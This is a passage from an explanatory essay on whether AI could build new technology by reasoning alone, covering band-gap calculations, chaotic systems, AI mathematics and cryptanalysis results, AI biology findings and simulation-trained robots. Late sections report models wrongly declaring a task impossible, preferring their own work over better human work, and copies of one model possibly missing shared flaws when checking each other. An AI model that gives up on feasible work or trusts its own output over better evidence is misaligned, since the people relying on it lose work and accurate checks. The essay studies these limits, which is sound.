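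Space probes are a better example. Because a probe is so expensive to replace, engineers put great effort into getting it right in advance, whereas programmers try things and fix what breaks. But probe engineers also test parts heavily. Samples of Curiosity's first heat shield material failed on the ground, and NASA replaced it. The example supports doing without a full-scale test, which is a much weaker claim than doing without measurements. The Human Genome Project doesn't support doing without measurements either. Yudkowsky and Soares say it finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, but the people running it removed a bottleneck by measuring faster.

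*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an essay from an online forum, argues more abstractly that experience helps only because it reveals how part of the world is structured, so anyone who learns that structure another way doesn't need the experience. For example, someone who has just heard the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre square is a good first move before playing a game. In the comments, the author adds that small experiments that don't involve a rocket could teach someone enough to build one right the first time, though this would usually cost more than building prototypes.

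That seems correct, but it doesn't explain how the designer learns the structure. The rules of noughts and crosses fit in a sentence, but the equivalent for Orion's heat shield included how easily gas passes through each block of Avcoat, which someone had to measure. One commenter objected that the essay named no major technology developed without practical experience. The author's best example was AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, but it learned from shapes that biologists had already measured.

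### Equations that take too long to solve

Even complete rules may not be enough, as the F-1 and laser fusion showed. The difficulty can be described more exactly for the band gap, which physicists have studied for decades. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. In principle, physicists can calculate it from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics.

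Suppose a physicist divides space into a coarse grid, with 10 points in each direction. One electron can then be in 1,000 places. But electrons affect one another, so the equation must include a number for every combination of places. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. That makes 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

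Physicists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory tracks only the density of electrons at each point, which takes 1,000 numbers on the same grid. But physicists then have to approximate how the electrons interact, and the simplest versions often give half the true band gap or less. GW, a more accurate method, takes much longer. In the usual versions, the time rises with the third power of the number of electrons for density functional theory and the fourth power for GW. The times in the table are based on an assumed 1 minute for density functional theory and 100 minutes for GW at 100 electrons.

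| Electrons | Simple method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Running a calculation for longer will not give the band gap of an unfamiliar crystal to within 1 percent, because the approximations themselves have errors larger than that. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, compared four versions of GW with measurements. The best was wrong by about 0.3 electronvolts on average, or roughly 14 percent of a typical gap of 2.2 electronvolts. The researchers had hoped to cover 472 materials but got results from the best version for only 101, all with six atoms or fewer in the crystal's repeating unit. The project used several million hours of processor time.

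Run times have since improved greatly. Graml, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Optical absorption spectra from the GW-Bethe-Salpeter framework for thousands of atoms*, used GW and a further step to calculate how a 4,616-atom flake of carbon and hydrogen absorbs light. The flake has well over 10,000 electrons, so according to the table, the GW part alone would have taken more than 19,000 years. They used a better algorithm and no machine learning. *StochasticGW-GPU* (2026) reports GW energies for molecules of more than 10,000 atoms. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Low-scaling GW calculations of quasi-particle energies for extended systems*, found that a method whose computing requirements grow more slowly with system size has an advantage even below 100 atoms. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms*, applied density functional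 theory to 100 million atoms. The fourth-power growth was a property of the algorithm, and researchers found ways to avoid it, which is good evidence for the view that reasoning alone can achieve a lot.

Machine learning speeds up GW further. *Deep Learning GW Quasiparticle Hamiltonians for Many-Body Excited-State Electronic Structure at Scale* (Gong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on GW results for small crystals and applied to much larger ones. In tests on diamond and gallium phosphide, its results were within a few thousandths of an electronvolt of GW's. But because it was trained on GW results, it also reproduces GW's errors.

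Accuracy has improved less than speed. Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, trained a network on measured band gaps to predict the error in a fast calculation, and then corrected for it. On a benchmark of 132 materials, the average error fell from 1.13 electronvolts to 0.41, compared with 0.28 for GW, which takes a thousand times as much computation. For the benchmark materials left out of training, the error was 0.48. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by getting more out of existing data. However, the corrections got worse when the team trained the network on a larger but noisier set of measurements.

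Physicists can also improve a fast method without new measurements by training it on slow, very accurate calculations of small systems. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, did this for molecules and got better results than leading methods that need more computation. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, extended the idea to solids. They removed all data on solid platinum and its surfaces from the training set, and their method still predicted where carbon monoxide attaches to a platinum surface, which standard fast methods get wrong. *Position* (2026) describes neural networks that approximate the full Schrödinger equation, and reports that researchers cut the computation needed to train one for large pieces of a solid 50-fold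 by starting from a network trained on small pieces.

Small errors in energy can still cause large errors in calculated reaction rates, because the rates depend exponentially on energy. Abdallah and colleagues note that the choice of approximation can change the calculated rate of ammonia production by up to a factor of 100. At the temperature of an ammonia plant, an error of 0.28 electronvolts in the energy needed to start a reaction is enough to change the calculated rate by that much.

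No method has reached 1 percent accuracy for arbitrary materials, but that was a harsh target because the measurements themselves vary by more. Carvalho and colleagues found that when a material had been measured several times, the highest and lowest values typically differed by 0.20 electronvolts, or about 9 percent of a typical gap. Großmann and colleagues trust their best calculations enough to use them to flag doubtful measurements. Part of the scatter comes from differences between samples. A calculation usually describes a perfect crystal, but a real piece of silicon contains impurities and defects, and solving the equation exactly would not reveal which ones.

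A designer can often use familiar materials such as silicon, whose band gaps are already listed in handbooks, and avoid calculating them. For a new material, rough calculations can narrow the search. Of 73 materials whose measured gaps suit a solar cell, Carvalho and colleagues' corrected calculation placed 31 in the right range. Calculations like this are much more useful to someone who can make and test the candidates than to someone who has to choose the right one without testing.

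### Systems that amplify small errors

Better algorithms help much less in predicting chaotic systems, such as the weather, in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error is 1,000 times its starting size. The forecast then lasts about ten days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more precisely would extend it by only about ten days.

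Pinball is chaotic, so the ball's path can be predicted only seconds ahead. If each bounce off a bumper multiplies an error in the ball's position by five, an error the width of an atom grows to about 2 centimetres after 12 bounces. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects even a very powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only marginally further ahead than today's computers can (*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, 2024).

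Engineers get around this by designing things that don't depend on such predictions. A good pinball player keeps the ball near the flippers and away from the bumpers. A roof keeps out the rain even though nobody can forecast rain a month ahead. Averages are often predictable even when the details are not, which is why the Wrights' tables gave the right lift although the air over a wing swirls chaotically. A device can also correct itself as it runs. The Space Shuttle's designers got the angle of its body flap wrong, but the control system moved the flap until the nose was at the right angle. This works only if the sensors work, as the loss of the Mars lander Schiaparelli showed.

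A designer has less control over what happens outside the device than inside it. Bravo's designers could not control the wind, and a normal forecasting error of 10 degrees made the fallout worse. Chaos therefore seems to limit predictions of whether a machine will work less than it limits predictions of the machine's effects on its surroundings.

Pinball is also an example of how a reasoner might need fewer experiments but still need some. A commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* points out that an unfamiliar table has worn patches and faulty bumpers, so nobody could play it expertly from a photograph alone. A person might need thousands of games to learn the table, but an AI with good sensors might only need to watch a ball roll over every part of it a few times.

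### Waiting for results

The same commenter says the disagreement is over whether an AI would do 500 years of research in five weeks or in 50 years, with the same result either way. On that view, the need for experiments mainly affects how long the research takes.

Amodei treats intelligence as one input among several, so more of it helps little when another is scarce, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. Besides chaos, he lists physical laws, the need for data and the speed of the outside world as limits. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and greater intelligence might help them mostly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time, and each may depend on the one before. Ten two-month experiments take two months if they can all run at once but 20 if they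 must run in sequence. In sequence, an AI that planned each one in a second would save only the time people would have spent thinking between experiments.

Amodei still expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, for instance by inventing an experiment on cells that replaces a slower one on animals. He thinks the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast, partly because people could have made many past ones years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The area rule and Ufimtsev's theory of radar scattering also sat unused in print. However, the AI that Amodei imagines can order materials and direct laboratories, so his estimate is not for an AI that can only reason. A reader of the old papers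 could have proposed editing genes with CRISPR, but someone had to try it on living cells to find out whether it worked.

The research organisation Forethought expects data shortages to slow AI progress without stopping it from accelerating (*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, 2026). For example, if missing data made each of three successive advances take 50 percent longer, advances that would have taken 12, 8 and 5⅓ months would take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each would still be faster than the last. Forethought also expects AI to invent ways of learning that need no more examples than a person does.

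That argument is mainly about AI research, where the experiments run on computers. It is harder to apply to physical devices, because learning from few examples still requires some. In 1944 nobody had measured how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons, so even the best learning method would have had no measurements to learn from.

### Judging one technology at a time

General arguments cannot settle how long a particular technology would take to develop. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult specific inventions are. It proposes choosing one technology and defining it exactly, stating what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimating how long they would need.

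This builds on exploratory engineering, in which people work out a detailed path to a technology that nobody can build yet. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for a rocket's speed to argue that space travel was possible:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Staying in a low orbit takes a speed of about 8 kilometres per second. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to start out about 7 times as heavy as it ends up, before allowing for gravity and air resistance. That is difficult but possible. With gunpowder, whose exhaust leaves at roughly 1 kilometre per second, the rocket would have to start out about 3,000 times as heavy. Tsiolkovsky was writing 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI's other example of success is the writer Arthur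 C. Clarke, who proposed relaying radio and telephone signals through three satellites above the equator about 19 years before this was done.

Both men relied on physics that had already been thoroughly tested, the conservation of momentum and the law of gravity. They could also leave out most of what made the technology hard to build. The rocket equation does not describe how fuel burns, and the F-1's engineers, who knew the equation well, still needed about 2,000 test firings before the engine reliably recovered from a disturbance. So exploratory engineering is good at showing that something is possible, but much less good at producing a working design.

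Calculation can also mislead. The hydrogen bomb design that physicists favoured in 1942 looked feasible on paper for eight years before longer calculations counted against it. Epoch AI admits that it chose examples that illustrate its point, and says that including failed attempts might make the results look far less favourable.

Even a rough estimate of difficulty can be useful, though. If a billion AIs no better than human experts could develop something in a few years, then a billion more capable ones could too, even if we don't know how they would think. The more capable AIs might also develop things that the expert-level ones could not.

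### When a wrong forecast adds to the danger

Most people in this dispute treat bad predictions as a limit on what an AI could achieve, but Nielsen draws the opposite lesson from Bravo. Its designers failed to predict how lithium-7 would react, and the bomb was far more powerful than they wanted. He sees the reaction as one of many dangers latent in nature that people may discover too late. His other examples, all meant to be useful, include asbestos, leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. An AI that sped up technology would also speed up the discovery of such dangers, but defences against them often depend on institutions that change slowly.

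A wrong prediction can make a project less capable and more dangerous at the same time. Most surprises may make a device work worse, since many things have to go right for it to perform as predicted. The Wrights' glider, Koon and the first ignition experiments all fell short of their forecasts. The Comet's cabins did too, lasting for far fewer flights than de Havilland expected, and 56 people died in two accidents.

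How accurate a prediction has to be also depends on what the designer cares about. Amodei lists one more limit, constraints from humans. Many things can't be done without breaking laws or hurting people, and an AI with good values would not want to do them. An AI without such values would not be held back by this limit and could also skip much of the calculating.

The Castle Bravo task force needed forecasts of the winds, the height of the cloud and the size of the coral grains to protect people. A builder with no concern for the islanders would not have needed them, and the device exploded even though the yield forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.5. The F-1's engineers kept working on an injector that had already run smoothly for three hours, because astronauts were going to depend on it. A builder willing to lose an occasional rocket might have stopped there.

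A builder who needs only one success can manage with much poorer predictions than one who cannot tolerate a failure. About 55 percent of new rockets succeed on their first flight. If four attempts each had that chance and failed independently, at least one would succeed 96 percent of the time, but all four would succeed only 9 percent of the time. The advantage of making several attempts disappears if they all share the same design flaw, as both of Ariane 5's guidance units did.

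A builder who doesn't care about side effects still has to make the device itself work. Xenon-135 would have stopped the Hanford reactor whatever its owners cared about. Some side effects would also affect the builder. Even a physicist who cared about nobody else would have wanted to know whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the air.

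## What AI systems have achieved with and without experiments

Much of the argument about what AI could achieve by reasoning alone concerns systems far more capable than any that exist. By late 2026, the record of existing systems varied widely by field. They had solved well-known problems in mathematics and found weaknesses in cryptographic methods without any laboratory work. In biology and engineering, they had mostly produced ideas that people still had to test.

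### Open problems in mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have at most five such pairs, when they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large n this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had found a counterexample.

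Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model and reports that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom OpenAI had asked for comments, wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to meriting publication in a top journal.

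In July Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question about polynomials. Around the start of August OpenAI announced another batch of results, described in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. One of the ten, discussed in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026), concerned quantum games. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success, so the ten solutions do not give a success rate.

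The proof about Erdős's points used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. This is encouraging for what AI can do by reasoning alone, because people had overlooked connections of this kind, as they did with the area rule.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reasoning alone. A mathematician has nothing to measure, no physical process to leave out and no hardware that could fail. Only the reasoning can go wrong, and another mathematician can find the mistake by reading the proof. If someone writes the proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can also test each step against the rules of logic.

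### Two attacks on cryptographic methods

HAWK is a method for signing digital messages so that recipients can confirm who sent them. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

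HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but had not established whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, this cut the expected work of an attack from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

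Anthropic released a program that carries out the attack, which should take about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Doing 67 million times as much work would take the same server about 28,000 years. Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to double in length to provide the security originally expected. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com. Leiden University, whose researchers helped design HAWK, also describes the finding as a weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

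A tester can easily check the HAWK attack by picking a secret key at random, running the attack program and seeing whether it recovers the key. This full-scale test takes a few hours of computing. As with Ariane 5's guidance software, the tester can run the actual program.

Mythos's other result was much harder to check. AES, a standard method for encrypting internet traffic, scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study weakened versions with fewer. Mythos found an attack on a seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Nobody can run the attack, because the attacker would first have to get 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted. At a billion messages a second, encrypting them would take nearly 100,000 times the age of the universe.

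No trial of the AES attack was possible, so people had to confirm it by reasoning. Even though the subject is purely mathematical, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, whereas Mythos had developed it in about a week. The researchers were not cryptographers, and specialists might have been quicker.

According to Anthropic, Mythos developed both attacks by reading published work and testing its ideas in computational experiments. Those experiments needed no new physical measurements, so they still count as reasoning-only capability. But they provided a quick way to detect wrong ideas, which the designers of the first bombs and reactors lacked.

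### The value of a cheap and accurate check

Suppose an AI's ideas for solving a hard problem are right one time in a thousand. If it can submit only one idea, it will almost certainly fail. But if a computer can check each idea immediately, the AI can try 5,000, and the chance that at least one is right is more than 99 percent. If each check is a two-week laboratory experiment, testing 5,000 ideas one after another would take 192 years. A hundred laboratories in parallel would still need about two years.

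*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast. In mathematics, AI systems have made progress on old problems by generating and scoring large numbers of candidates, because checking each one takes almost no effort. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result may only partly answer the question.

The accuracy of the check also matters. About five of the 5,000 ideas are good. If all the good ideas pass the check but 1 percent of the bad ones do too, about 50 bad ideas pass along with the five good ones, so about ten of every eleven ideas that pass are bad.

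A simulation of a physical device is this kind of imperfect check. Searching through more designs can make the result worse, since the highest-scoring design may owe its score to an error in the simulation. An AI without a laboratory could therefore search millions of rocket engine designs and choose one that works only in simulation. This is a good reason not to assume that success in mathematics will carry over to hardware.

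### What AI has found in biology and chemistry

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology (MIT Technology Review, *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, 2026, in Japanese). According to CNN, the agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, but a researcher who had worked in Copenhagen called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude.

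The databases consist of measurements that biologists have already made, so the search supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that past observations may contain answers nobody has noticed. But in early October the enzyme system's function was still unknown. Its resemblance to CRISPR suggests what it might do, though finding out requires testing the enzymes in a test tube or a living cell.

Google reports a case that got further, in which its AI system Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026), a company presentation, cancer specialists selected some of the proposals for testing, and laboratory experiments confirmed the predictions. Since the specialists chose what to test, the result reflects their judgement as well as the AI's proposals. The experiments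 were done outside the body, so they do not show that the drugs would help patients.

Automating the laboratory does not guarantee a reliable check either. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix and heat powders under the direction of AI, reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. A group including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The predictions had assumed that each element occupies its own positions in a crystal, but in real materials different elements often share positions. The A-Lab had made real measurements, but the software that analysed them did not reliably detect this sharing, so people had to find the error.

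### The backlog of untested hypotheses

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. If AI could settle most scientific questions by reasoning, scientists who use it should have fewer ideas waiting for a test.

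In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) adds that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. He warns that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users.

A scientist with a growing backlog may still be better off, because having more good ideas lets the same laboratory test the best of them. But the survey did not measure whether the extra hypotheses were any good. Scientists may also not yet have tried to replace experiments with AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science.

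Checking the AI's work also takes up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and 45 minutes.

Robots could reduce the backlog, but James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder when animals are involved. Existing automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

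### Hardware designed by software

The closest parallels to the historical cases are machines that software designed and people built. In June 2024, LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, announced that a small rocket engine designed by its software, Noyron, had worked on its first firing, at a commercial test site in England. The engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, like the F-1, but produced less than a thousandth of the F-1's thrust. That December, the company reported that a second engine, with an unconventional nozzle, had also worked the first time.

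These are the company's own accounts, although an outside firm operated the test stand. Two successes in two attempts are weak evidence of reliability, since a designer who succeeds half the time would succeed twice in a row one time in four. The F-1's history also suggests that a small engine is a much easier problem.

People also did much of the work. Noyron's developers wrote physical laws and engineering rules into it, and many such rules come from earlier tests. It is not a language model that worked out rocketry from a library. People then had the engine 3D-printed in copper, prepared it and ran the firing. The result shows that a program can quickly turn existing engineering knowledge into a new engine, which is useful evidence about a designer with a good library, but it is little evidence of what the program could do where the library has gaps.

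Radio chips are a more favourable case. In late 2024 a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University reported training neural networks to predict how metal shapes on a chip handle radio waves. A program then searched for shapes with the desired behaviour and produced irregular layouts that a human designer would be unlikely to draw. The team had some of them made, and measurements confirmed that they worked. Sengupta cautioned that the method also produces faulty designs, which people still have to correct.

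The equations for radio waves are complete, and computers can solve them accurately for something as small as a chip component. Lockheed's engineers had the same advantage when designing their faceted aircraft, but designers of rocket engines do not have it.

### Robots trained in simulation

A robot can practise far more in a simulation than in a workshop, and falling over there causes no damage. Its later performance in reality directly measures how good the simulation was.

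In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The engineers knew their simulation was inaccurate, so they varied the friction, the size of the cube and many other quantities during training. A robot that can handle every simulated version is more likely to handle the real one. The real hand completed the moves for a fully scrambled cube in 20 percent of trials, and for a half-scrambled one in 60 percent. A conventional program worked out which moves to make, so the failures were in handling the cube.

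This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion to build something that works whichever guess is true. Unlike a bomb, the robot can also correct its movements as it goes.

Other teams got better results by measuring the part of the machine they could not simulate well. In 2019 researchers at ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot to walk and run. They could reliably calculate how its body and legs would move, but its motors were too complicated to model accurately from theory. So they recorded the real motors for a few minutes, trained a neural network to imitate them, and put the network into the simulation. The robot then ran faster than it had with earlier methods. This approach meets Oliver and colleagues' condition for a reliable prediction.

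Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, used the same approach in 2022. Its developers corrected the simulation with a small amount of data from real flights, and Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It had been trained for one track, and a change in lighting could have interfered with its camera.

These cases are several years old, and both robots and simulators have improved since. But they suggest that a few minutes of well-chosen measurements can be more useful than thousands of years of simulated practice. A designer allowed no measurements would be at a large disadvantage, but access to even a small workshop might remove most of it.

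### How well models judge their own predictions

A designer who cannot test anything needs to know which predictions to distrust in order to add margin in the right places. Some specialised models provide useful confidence estimates. AlphaFold, for example, gives a confidence score for each part of the protein shape it predicts. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data and found that parts with high scores were usually accurate, but about 10 percent of the predictions with the highest scores had substantial errors.

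AlphaFold scores well because it learned from a very large number of measured proteins. The forecast of the 2022 fusion shot likewise used earlier shots of a similar design to estimate its uncertainty. Neither method would be available for the first device of its kind.

General-purpose models have to judge their own ideas without such a record, and they both reject good ideas and accept bad ones. When Anthropic's researchers first asked Claude to improve the attack on AES, it concluded that the task was impossible. It found the new attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for something original. During the work on HAWK, one agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second agent showed that it could work.

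In cryptography, an agent's excessive pessimism did little harm, because another agent could try again and a program could check the result. In a physical project with no tests, if a model wrongly rejected a good design, the mistake might never be discovered.

Epoch AI has found the opposite fault, that models accept work already done too readily. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

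The tasks did not involve predicting how physical devices behave, and the models are improving quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65 percent in October. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The models' tendency to rely on their first attempts may therefore be temporary, and the people running a model can already tell it to try again.

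An AI system's preference for its own work is more worrying when checking has to replace experiments. If copies of one model check each other's designs, they may all miss the same flaw, and adding more copies would not help.
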